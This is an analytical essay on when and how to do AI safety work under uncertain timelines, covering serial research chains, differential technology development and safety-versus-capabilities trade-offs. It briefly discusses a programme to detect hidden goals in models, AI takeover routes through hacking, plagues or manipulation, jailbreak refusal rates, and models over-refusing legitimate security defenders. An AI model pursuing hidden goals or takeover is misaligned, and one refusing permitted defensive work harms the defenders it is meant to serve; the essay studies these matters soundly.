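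In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders should spend faster when research is either highly serial or highly parallelisable than when it is in between. This result doesn't settle what to work on first. "Serial" in their model means that research gets more expensive as it accumulates, because only a few people can solve the problems that remain. The model has no minimum time for a chain of research, and they say they can't yet explain the serial result.

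### Spreading work over short and long deadlines

The steady 6% was a simplification, and real forecasts have a different shape. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and he gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. His median hadn't changed by July 2026, though he couldn't rule out such AI arriving in nine months, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

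Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years, and he doesn't claim that his own guess is better than everyone else's. A single number is also a poor summary of a broad forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, gives a 28% chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later still. On these figures, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

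Over the next decade or so, Ord's forecast is close to a constant 6% chance each year that the deadline arrives, which would put the median at about 11 years. But Ord gives a 10% chance that the deadline is more than a century away, while a constant 6% a year gives 0.2%. If we assume a constant rate between each date he gives and the next, the yearly chance is about 6.5% between years 5 and 12 and then falls below 2%.

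This changes the rule for long chains in a way that people who favour serial work may not like. After a three-year delay, a five-year chain keeps about 82% of its chance of finishing in time, while a fifteen-year chain keeps about 95%. The fifteen-year chain succeeds only if AI takes a long time to arrive, in which case three years probably won't matter much. A broad forecast therefore makes waiting less harmful for the longest projects, unless late staff or a warning give a separate reason to begin. The sudden drop after year 12 comes from joining up a few points, so the real effect is more gradual.

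An unknown deadline also makes it a mistake to give up on slow projects. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. A one-in-five chance that AI arrives first still leaves the book with 80% of its value. He applies the same reasoning to doctorates, foundational research, new organisations and the training of students. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI. He recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. That is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember the fields that succeeded than the ones that failed.

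The first commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagrees about what most people should do. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, a slightly different milestone from Ord's. With those numbers, a five-year project keeps half its value. The commenter also thinks that work for a short deadline usually remains useful if the deadline turns out to be long, and that the reverse is less true. If so, preparing for an early deadline guards against one and loses little if the deadline is late. This seems right for tools, datasets and trained people, but it is less convincing for long chains of research, because a series of one-year projects won't necessarily add up to the first ten years of work on a theory.

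*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a more formal argument for prioritising early deadlines. Many people will be around to work on a problem that has to be solved in forty years, but only people working now can help with one that has to be solved in five. If work has diminishing returns, an hour spent on the early problem does more good because fewer other hours go into it.

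He assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is to within several powers of ten. In that case the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to that total. His model compares an early deadline, $S$, with a later one, $L$:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

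Here $v$ is the value of an extra unit of work, $p$ the probability of that deadline, $n$ how well today's work would fit the problem, and $r$ the total work the problem will eventually receive. In 2015 he counted the next twenty years as early and the fifty after that as late, and asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, an early deadline was about a fifth as likely as a late one, but work on it was worth 3.3 times as much.

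A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that an effort made today keeps growing until the deadline. It multiplies the same 0.22 by the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models and takes them as weak support for doing more about early deadlines. The support is weak because the five estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and that difference alone moves the first model's result from 0.46 to 9.9.

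His argument still works with newer dates. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance that the deadline falls in the first five years and a 30% chance that it falls in the next seven. If today's work fits both periods equally well, direct work for the first period is worth more as long as the problem in the later period receives over 1.5 times as much total work as the problem in the first. It very probably would, because the field is growing and would have seven more years.

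However, the model treats all labour as interchangeable, so it leaves out serial depth. If a project needs ten years of sequential work and the deadline is in five, extra effort won't finish it in time. Once serial depth is included, Cotton-Barratt's argument favours projects that are both direct and short. DeepMind made this kind of choice. Because it finds powerful AI by 2030 plausible, it wants "anytime" protections, which developers could quickly add to their existing training methods. It recognises that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but says it is unclear whether they would be ready in time.

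An early deadline may also need different work from a late one. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an EA Forum page, gives the example that if climate change does great damage in the next decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback effect, not accumulated industrial warming. Ord expects that AI arriving in 2028 would come from companies much like today's, while by 2035 the leaders, the core technology and the politics of AI may all be different. Work that depends on the details of current systems or on knowing current executives is less useful the later the deadline is.

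The field as a whole should prepare for both early and late deadlines, but an individual team can focus on one. Forethought's note suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on short deadlines, and that funders should concentrate on deadlines nearer 2035, since funding takes time to produce new researchers. A first-year student can hardly help before 2028, so her comparative advantage is in longer projects. Ord believes that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early deadline rather than just insuring against one. Nobody has a good count of how many projects are aimed at each deadline, so it is hard to tell whether he is right.

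### The case for waiting

Some safety problems may be impossible to study until stronger models exist, and later AI systems may do the work faster and more cheaply. Both are better reasons to wait than general uncertainty.

Research begun long before AGI may not apply to the systems that need to be made safe. Ord notes that neither transformers nor large language models existed nine years before he wrote. A team that began a nine-year series of dependent research steps then would have chosen its question without knowing about the systems it now has to make safe. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of today's research on language models will still be useful.

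But that guess assumes AGI arrives late. If it arrives in 2029, it will probably resemble current models, and far more of the research will still apply. Research on current systems therefore keeps most of its value if the deadline is early, which is when the people working today matter most. Waiting for a stronger model also leaves less time to study it. If a dangerous capability first appears two years before the deadline, any work that starts from it must take less than two years. Researchers can shorten that work by, for example, writing definitions and building tools on weaker models beforehand.

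The second reason appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, someone who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its output will then swamp theirs. But according to the paper, many other problems need attention now. The argument for leaving problems to an aligned superintelligence can't apply to alignment, because somebody has to align the superintelligence first.

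People could still leave much of alignment to weaker AI researchers, as Leike proposes. Whether they can afford to depends on the gap between the arrival of those researchers and the deadline. If AI works through a chain $s$ times faster than people and the gap is $g$ years, it can cover $s \times g$ years of the chain. People have to do the rest beforehand:

$$\text{years of the chain to finish first} = \max(0,\; D - s g)$$

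Suppose a chain of research would take people ten years and the gap is one year. If AI works three times faster than people, people have to do seven years of the work first. At five times faster they have to do five years, and at ten times faster none. But if even one of the ten years consists of experiments that AI can't speed up, those experiments fill the whole gap, and people have to finish the other nine years of work first.

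The faster AI can do research, the less time early human work saves. Three years of human work saves a year of AI time if AI is three times faster, and less than two months if it is twenty times faster. Those two months would matter little if there is a long gap between AI becoming able to do the research and the deadline, but they could determine whether the work is finished if the gap is only a few months. Nobody knows how long the gap will be, though slowing AI development at the right moment could lengthen it.

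There is a good case for waiting to do a large survey of model behaviour, or a set of fixes that are easy to score. The work is short, agents will probably soon do it for much less money, and the models it covers will be out of date in a few years anyway. The case for waiting is much weaker for conceptual work, because agents would have to become good at open-ended questions early enough for people to check their answers before the deadline.

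### An order of work for a small team

Suppose a team of four is running the hypothetical programme from earlier, which aims to show that a training method doesn't leave a model with a hidden goal. The programme takes eight years, or six if the people building the goal-reading tool can start with a rough definition. If the deadline has a 6% chance of arriving each year, the team has a 61% chance of finishing in time on the eight-year schedule and a 69% chance on the six-year one.

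The team might spend its first three months finding out whether the question is worth six years. All four try a rough definition on an existing model, ask which other groups are working on the problem, and look for results that would make the programme pointless. This reduces their chance of finishing in time by about 1.5%. If the rough definition is good enough to build on, they continue as follows, counting from the end of the trial.

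| When | Work | Reason for doing it then |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 3 | Two people build the goal-reading tool | It is on the critical path, and newcomers couldn't shorten it later |
| Years 0 to 2 | One person makes the definition precise | The planted models depend on it |
| Year 0 to 1 | One person makes a crude test that developers could use at once | It is useful by itself if the deadline comes early |
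| Years 1 to 3 | The same person writes instructions and scoring tools for the later work | They let new staff or AI agents join without long training |
| Years 2 to 3 | The person who finished the definition builds the planted models | The trial needs them in year 3 |
| Years 3 to 4 | The team tries the tool on the planted models, while new staff or agents survey existing models | The survey can wait until now without delaying anything, and newer models will be available |
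| Years 4 to 6 | The team works out whether the result carries over to larger models | This depends on both the trial and the survey |

The crude test has a 93% chance of being built and trialled before the deadline. It may catch only the most obvious hidden goals, but if AI arrives in two years, it will be the only thing the team has finished. One person can build it without delaying the tool, because more people wouldn't speed up work on the tool. A team of one would do better to finish the crude test first.

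If the rough definition fails, the two toolmakers have to wait for the precise one before they can build the tool, and the programme's length goes back to eight years. In the meantime, they could explore a second definition or help with the crude test. They shouldn't start the survey just to stay busy, since most of it would need redoing.

The team should review the order once a year. If after one year it has good evidence that the deadline is only two years away, it can't finish the remaining five years of the chain, and everyone should move to the crude test. If agents become good at open-ended research, the team could try them on the carry-over argument early, while there is still time to check their work. The team should be more cautious about switching to a tempting new question. Three years in, the original programme has three years left and an 83% chance of finishing in time, while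 a new six-year programme would have a 69% chance. To justify switching, the new question would have to be about a fifth more likely to be the right one.

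## Which technologies to speed up and which to delay

Funders and governments choose between technologies as well as between research projects. Bostrom's principle includes no method for distinguishing protective technologies from dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues provided part of one by sorting technologies into four classes.

| Class | What technologies in it do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
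| Risk-increasing | Cause gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Methods for making viruses spread more easily |
| Safety | Change a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a power station; locks that stop anyone arming a nuclear weapon without a code |
| Defensive | Reduce the risk without changing the risky technology | Encryption that a quantum computer can't break |
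| Substitute | Provide the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Most of these examples come from a book chapter by Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors. Safety technologies protect people only if they are used properly. Sandberg notes that the American armed forces resisted the nuclear locks for years and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

A technology can also belong to different classes for different risks. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with CFCs. This reduced the risk of poisoning from leaks, but CFCs turned out to destroy ozone. Anyone using the classification therefore has to name the risk first. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way of generating options, which governments should then weigh against everything else they care about.

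### Questions to ask about each technology

Differential technological development aims to shorten the period when people can do harm with one technology and nobody can yet prevent that harm with another. Suppose small groups will be able to engineer a pandemic from year 6, and good protection will be in use from year 10. If each unprotected year brings a 3% chance of catastrophe, the chance over a gap of $G$ years is $1 - 0.97^G$.

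| Change | Danger arrives | Protection in use | Chance of catastrophe in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 6 | year 10 | 11% |
| Protection comes two years sooner | year 6 | year 8 | 6% |
| Danger comes two years later | year 8 | year 10 | 6% |
| Both come two years sooner | year 4 | year 8 | 11% |

This assumes the protection is perfect. If it only halves the yearly risk, bringing it forward by two years does about half as much good.

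For each technology on the list, a funder can start by asking who gains from it and whether the people it protects are the ones who pay for it. Nielsen thinks markets supply safety very well when customers face an obvious and immediate danger. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet, and three of them crashed in the first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection when the harm falls on strangers, arrives decades later or is hard to measure, so a grant changes more in those cases than it would in aviation.

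The next question is whether the technology favours attack or defence. One test is to imagine that everyone, including attackers, gets it on the same day. A better air filter would not help an attacker. A program that finds software flaws would reveal the same flaws to both sides, so the outcome would depend on whether the software's owners can fix them before anyone exploits them.

The value of speeding up a technology also depends on whether it would arrive anyway, and when. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, and Sandberg says the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. A technology that would arrive anyway can therefore take a century and a half to do so. If companies will build a virus detector by 2030 without help and a grant would bring it forward to 2029, the grant adds one year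 of detection, however good the detector is.

The last question is how far funding, regulation or access rules can shift the date. Sandberg's chapter contains a useful set of precedents.

| What people tried | Result |
|---|---|
| The US stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos (1996) | Private and state funders continued the work |
| The US barred banks from processing payments to gambling sites (2006) | Some gamblers got round the rule, but no large American-facing market grew |
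| The US restricted exports of strong encryption (1990s) | The restrictions largely failed, because code is easy to copy |
| States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle (1995) | Interest stayed low, though states developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors |
| States controlled nuclear materials and key components | Nuclear weapons spread slowly, with much help from political pressure |
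| Governments and companies supported solar power for decades | Panels got about 20% cheaper each time the total shipped doubled |

He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or when many people badly want it. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Bans reduce open research and commercial sales much more than they reduce private tinkering, since most scientists and companies want to stay within the law.

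Efforts to speed up a technology are also limited by time and money. If each doubling of cumulative production makes solar panels 20% cheaper, ten doublings make them 89% cheaper, but that took decades of support. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, at a price that only a superpower in an arms race would pay. A small funder will usually do better with a neglected field, where early studies teach a lot, or with a device that already works but needs to become cheaper. Sandberg adds that a technological fix is most likely to succeed if it acts directly on the cause of the harm and people can agree on how to measure its success.

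### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, defends "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that favour defence, on the condition that they don't give more control to a central authority.

Bostrom was willing to rely on responsible countries staying ahead and listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin wants protection that works even if the wrong people are in charge, because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. His main example is Covid. He says government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

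Buterin was also much less willing than Bostrom to delay anything. He argued that growth has been very good for people, and that slowing down can work for a while in some fields but not forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Critics from AI safety replied that his approach might be fine with half a century to prepare, but not if AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his position and set out what he would support if the critics were right.

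He would begin with legal liability, holding users responsible first because they decide what an AI system does, then the companies that deploy and develop it, which have the money to pay for large damages. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers.

If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would apply to every machine or none, so governments couldn't exempt their own armed forces. This fits poorly with decentralisation, since any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin would presumably answer that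 a veto that affects everyone equally is hard to use for domination, and that may be the best anyone can do with a pause.

He justifies the pause by saying that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of work that people can divide up, but it can't be true of research whose stages each take years and must be done in order. Such research is the most likely to need the extra time.

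### Nielsen's doubts about bans and lists

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban is still worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opponents of nuclear power never got a general ban, but they plausibly made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. Governments can also sometimes slow a technology by putting pressure on a single company. ASML, a Dutch firm, has a near monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

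Nielsen worries more about institutions than about any particular list of technologies to speed up or delay. A society that leaves technology to the market will keep neglecting risks that customers don't feel, however well the technologies are sorted. He therefore restates the alignment problem as getting a liberal society to put protective technology first while keeping its liberal values. Aligning one company's AI wouldn't solve this, because someone else could build an unaligned one. His version describes the whole problem better, but it is also a much larger problem, and he says his notes make frustratingly little progress on it.

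Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's original 2023 account didn't specify which changes to the market it would need. Liability is one such change, and the 2025 essay proposes another, called deep funding, for projects that benefit everybody but have nothing to sell. People are bad at judging the total value of such things. In a well-known study, they offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Buterin would instead ask jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models would make the comparisons the jurors had no time for, and the models that best matched the jurors would get the most weight. This could direct money to unglamorous software that thousands of other projects depend on. It is less clear how it would help with a defence against something that hasn't happened yet, because the jurors would have no results to compare.

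### A biological case: cleaner air and vaccines

Suppose a funder wants to reduce the risk from engineered pathogens and is considering five technologies, one of which needs some explanation. Researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves between wild animals, which would be cheap but could go badly wrong. Sandberg suggests that delivering the vaccine without a virus might do the same more safely. The answers below are rough judgements, and a virologist might dispute several.

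| Technology | Class | If attackers have it too | Would it come anyway? | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making pathogens more transmissible | Risk-increasing | Helps them directly | Probably, but later without public money | Delay it with conditions on grants |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Safety | Little help, unless they learn how to evade it | Partly, though sellers lose custom by refusing orders | Research grants and a legal duty to screen |
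| Cleaning indoor air | Defensive | No help | Slowly, because owners pay and visitors benefit | Building standards and public purchasing |
| Vaccines against whole families of viruses | Defensive | They could protect their own side first | Slowly, because the worst pathogens don't exist yet | Grants that require open publication |
| Vaccines for wild animals that don't spread by themselves | Substitute | Little help | Uncertain | Grants before the spreading kind is ready |

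The screening of DNA orders shows why even a good safety technology needs continual work. Much of this screening compares an order with a list of known dangerous pathogens, so it can miss a new one. Sandberg says better methods must go beyond such lists, and that laboratory machines that print DNA on the spot will need their own safeguards.

Developers usually can't start on a vaccine until somebody has identified the pathogen, and then they have to design, test and produce it in that order. Air cleaning works against an airborne virus nobody has seen before, and people can install the equipment in millions of buildings at the same time, as long as they do so before the outbreak.

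Suppose infections double every three days and a vaccine takes 100 days. One infection would become about ten billion by then, more than the world's population. In reality, growth would slow as the virus ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late. If cleaner air and masks lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be about a thousand infections after 100 days, and the vaccine could stop the outbreak.

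Partial measures can also combine to end an outbreak that none of them would end alone. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Cleaner air that cuts transmission by 40% would lower that number to 1.8, and masks and testing that halve transmission would lower it to 1.5. Together they would lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 ending this way, with 60% of people wearing a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and staying at home if they are infected.

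His figures are invented, and so is the 40% here. Before spending a great deal, a funder most needs to know the real reduction from cleaner air. The reduction could be much lower for a virus that spreads mainly within households, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that doesn't travel through the air. Air cleaning still does well on all four questions. It has no obvious offensive use, owners have too little reason to buy it, and governments can require it.

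Vaccines are a slightly harder case. Nielsen considers them clearly protective overall, but points out that a country could use a vaccine offensively by withholding it from others, or by immunising its own people before releasing a virus. Publishing the recipe would remove most of that advantage. Buterin wants open instructions that any modern medical facility could follow, though these would also spread some skill in making biological products. Publishing is probably still worthwhile for a vaccine, but it would be a terrible idea for methods of making a virus more transmissible.

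### Early access for defenders

Any AI that finds software flaws can also help attackers, but software companies can let defenders use it first, so that owners repair their systems before attackers get an equally good tool.

OpenAI tried this with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a file.

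OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

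Such refusals also obstruct defenders, who often ask for the same things as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI had just released a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to vetted defenders, and it admitted in September that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to avoid obstructing defenders, because Fortune says it regards sales to them as a critical source of revenue.

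The largest published result so far is OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026. AI agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The agents ran on an early version of GPT-6 Cyber, a model based on Astra. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each working attack.

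| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws the agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working attacks that gave full control | 948 |
| Attacks on flaws nobody had known about | 588 |
| Critical findings that OpenAI reported with proposed fixes | 304 |
| Flaws fixed in the main version of Linux after ten days | 61 |
| Further flaws with fixes waiting | 43 |

The 588 and 304 come from IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, which notes that independent verification is still limited. The last two rows, from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), conflict with a report that developers had already patched everything. The rows seem more reliable than that report because they give separate counts for each stage. After ten days there were 61 fewer paths, so OpenAI's title was premature.

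The agents had reproduced the 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. Developers fixed about six a day, and at that pace 304 would take them seven weeks. Fixing has also lagged behind finding in Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help to repair open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that the project had 1,995 findings in 68 projects on 25 October. Its workers had written fixes for 679, and maintainers had accepted 466. Caution in accepting fixes is reasonable, because Trail of Bits found that more than 130 accepted changes had introduced 21 new faults, although none broke a security protection.

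Searching for flaws is parallelisable, but the flaws found must wait for maintainers to fix them. Suppose defenders get their tools six months before attackers and quickly find 3,000 flaws, of which maintainers can fix 300 a month. When attackers get the tools, 1,200 flaws are still open. Running twice as many search agents wouldn't reduce that number, but doubling the rate of repair would fix all 3,000 in five months.

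A patch also protects only the people who install it, and a public patch can show attackers where the flaw was. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), OpenAI now warns that a capable attacker with even a basic account on an out-of-date system should be assumed to have full control of it.

Some signs are encouraging. Mozilla has patched the 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in its Firefox browser. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026) quotes him, but it also reports that Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws attackers exploit had risen about as steeply as the number people disclose. Monthly disclosures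 rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Those counts end before Astra's release, so they can't show whether the limits on Astra helped.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers think the restrictions on Daybreak Blue leave defenders behind attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. How serious this is depends on how far the open models trail Astra. The restrictions mostly inconvenience honest people if the open models are nearly as good, but if those models are a year behind, defenders have a year in which broad access could do a lot of good.

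Giving defenders early access still looks better than releasing everything at once or giving them nothing. But it delays attackers only until another developer releases a similar model, and most of the benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Maintainers probably also need paid colleagues to review and test repairs, which free access doesn't provide.

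### Objections to the principle

People have often been badly wrong about what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with a method for making viruses more contagious, or when the technology improves and spreads gradually. He also thinks people agree more about what makes things safer than about what the future will bring. This reply is good for filters and vaccines but weak for general-purpose technologies such as AI. Sandberg accepts that general-purpose technologies are a poor fit for the principle.

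Even with good predictions, it can be hard to decide which technologies to speed up and which to delay. A country with a missile shield may feel safer about striking first, even though the shield sounds defensive. Nuclear weapons kept for retaliation can destroy cities, but their purpose is to prevent war. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or let companies influence what people think. Geoengineering might limit climate change, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen found that well-informed people often thought the answer in such cases was obvious but disagreed about what it was.

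A technology is easier to classify when it is divided into smaller parts. "Brain implants" is too broad a category to classify usefully, but a funder can prefer designs with open software and no single point of failure. A funder can also ask independent judges to review the classification regularly, as Nielsen advises. Neither step will settle every case, and AI research that improves both safety and capabilities is especially hard to divide.

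Another objection to delay is that rivals won't hold back. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Sandberg calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and points out that it works in reverse for protective technology. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of backing a good filter, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 65%, even though most of them decline. That is a strong reason to prefer speeding up protective technology where it will be effective. Delay is still possible, since OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks despite its competitors, but it is unclear whether a company would do so for two years.

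Trying to stop a technology can change the order in which technologies arrive, even if somebody will build it eventually, as in Bostrom's completion conjecture. Others say there is no point in trying in that case, but the order can matter a great deal. Sandberg observes that there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that having them first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. An imperfect ban that lasts two years is useful if protection arrives in that time, but if nobody is working on the protection, the ban only delays the catastrophe.

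The hardest objection is that defence may not be able to keep up in every field. The critics whom Buterin answered in January 2025 thought defence had too little time, but it may also have too many fields to cover. Buterin expects that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he wants defences against all three. Suppose those defences would stop 95% of attempts at hacking and manipulation, but only half of attempted plagues. An intelligent attacker would choose the plague and succeed half the time, so making computers still safer would hardly help.

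Secure software can't treat disease, so strong defence in one field doesn't always make up for weakness in another, though some people argue that it can and in war it sometimes does. Earlier successes are not very reassuring either, because people dealt with smog and the ozone hole after seeing the damage, and an engineered pandemic might not allow that. Buterin describes liability and the hardware pause as temporary, since he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer does about five years later. Five years would be enough time to install many air filters, but in a field where nobody knows what protection would look like, people can follow only Bostrom's advice to delay the danger, and the delay has to last until somebody finds a protection.

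## How to judge research that advances both safety and capabilities

Some AI research makes models both safer and more capable, so a funder can't simply classify it as something to speed up or delay. People who do such research often defend it by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities and is therefore good on net. Some give a ratio, such as two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress.

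Nate Soares thinks most research that advances both safety and capabilities does more harm than good. He argues that it shortens the time until advanced AI arrives in exchange for a little more parallelisable work, which was never the bottleneck. On his view, even research that yields two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress can do net harm if the alignment work is parallelisable.

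### Known and unknown deadlines

In Soares's toy model, AGI is 26 years away and the longest serial pieces of safety research take 25 years. A project that brought AGI two years closer would make success impossible, even if it finished all the parallelisable work at once. Bringing AGI eleven months closer would do no harm if the deadline were known, but when nobody knows the deadline, each lost month slightly lowers the chance of success.

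Let $S$ be the chance that enough time remains for the longest chain, and $h$ the amount by which that chance falls for each year lost. Let $p$ be the chance that the field finishes the parallel part in time. If the two are independent, the chance of finishing both is $Sp$. A project that costs $x$ years but raises $p$ to $p'$ is worthwhile if

$$(S - hx)\,p' > S\,p \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad x < \frac{S}{h}\left(1 - \frac{p}{p'}\right)$$

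Suppose there is a 40% chance that 25 years remain, and each lost year takes 3 percentage points off it. A project would raise the chance of finishing the parallel part from 80% to 85%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Calendar time the project costs | Enough time for the chain | Parallel part finished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 40% | 80% | 32.0% |
| Half a year | 38.5% | 85% | 32.7% |
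| One year | 37% | 85% | 31.5% |
| Two years | 34% | 85% | 28.9% |

The break-even point is just under 0.8 years, or a little over nine months.

With these numbers, a project that shortened the available time by two years but made success on the parallel part certain would raise the overall chance of success from 32% to 34%, whereas the same trade led to failure in the toy model. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on more than the existence of a 25-year chain of serial work.

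Soares's point about bottlenecks still holds, though. If the field already had a 98% chance of finishing the parallel part, a project that raised it to 99% would be worth doing only if it shortened the available time by no more than seven weeks. So the two sides disagree largely about whether institutions will do the parallel work anyway. Soares assumes they will, and anyone who doubts it should be willing to give up more calendar time for that work.

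The calculation also shows why Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research, such as agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose), even when it might advance capabilities. A project that took a year off the 25-year chain would raise $S$ to 43%. If it also brought AGI half a year closer, $S$ would still be 41.5%, and the chance of success would rise to 33.2% even if the parallel part didn't change. Soares also expects agent foundations researchers to be less likely to publish record-breaking results.

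He adds that unusual research is less likely to bring AGI forward but might bring it forward by more time. If mainstream researchers would have made the same discovery six months later, making it now can't bring AGI forward by more than six months.

### Objections to counting lost time

Most projects barely change when powerful AI arrives. Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models at OpenAI, guesses that his work there from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten. He thinks it brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. If a project brings powerful AI five days closer, on the numbers above it only has to raise the chance of finishing the parallel part from 80% to 80.1% to make up for the lost time.

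That is a good reason not to agonise over one project, but it does little to justify a whole field, because small losses add up. A hundred projects that each lose five days would together lose 1.4 years, and to make up for that they would have to raise the 80% to 89%. Most projects also barely improve safety, so a researcher who dismisses the loss because it is small should ask whether the benefit is any larger.

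Another objection is that capabilities research may have serial chains of its own. Suppose AGI requires a six-year chain of steps, and present staff will finish the rest of the capabilities work in four years. A safety team would then bring AGI closer only by shortening the six-year chain, since finishing the other work a year sooner wouldn't change when AGI arrives.

This is correct, but it helps only if such a chain exists. If developers can reach AGI mainly by scaling up current methods, then anything that makes training cheaper or brings in money for chips is on the critical path. That includes research that makes products more useful, because useful products attract customers and investors, who pay for larger training runs. A reader of Soares's post overlooked this funding effect when he argued that research on prompts or on the insides of models would hardly affect timing, since timing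 depends mostly on scaling.

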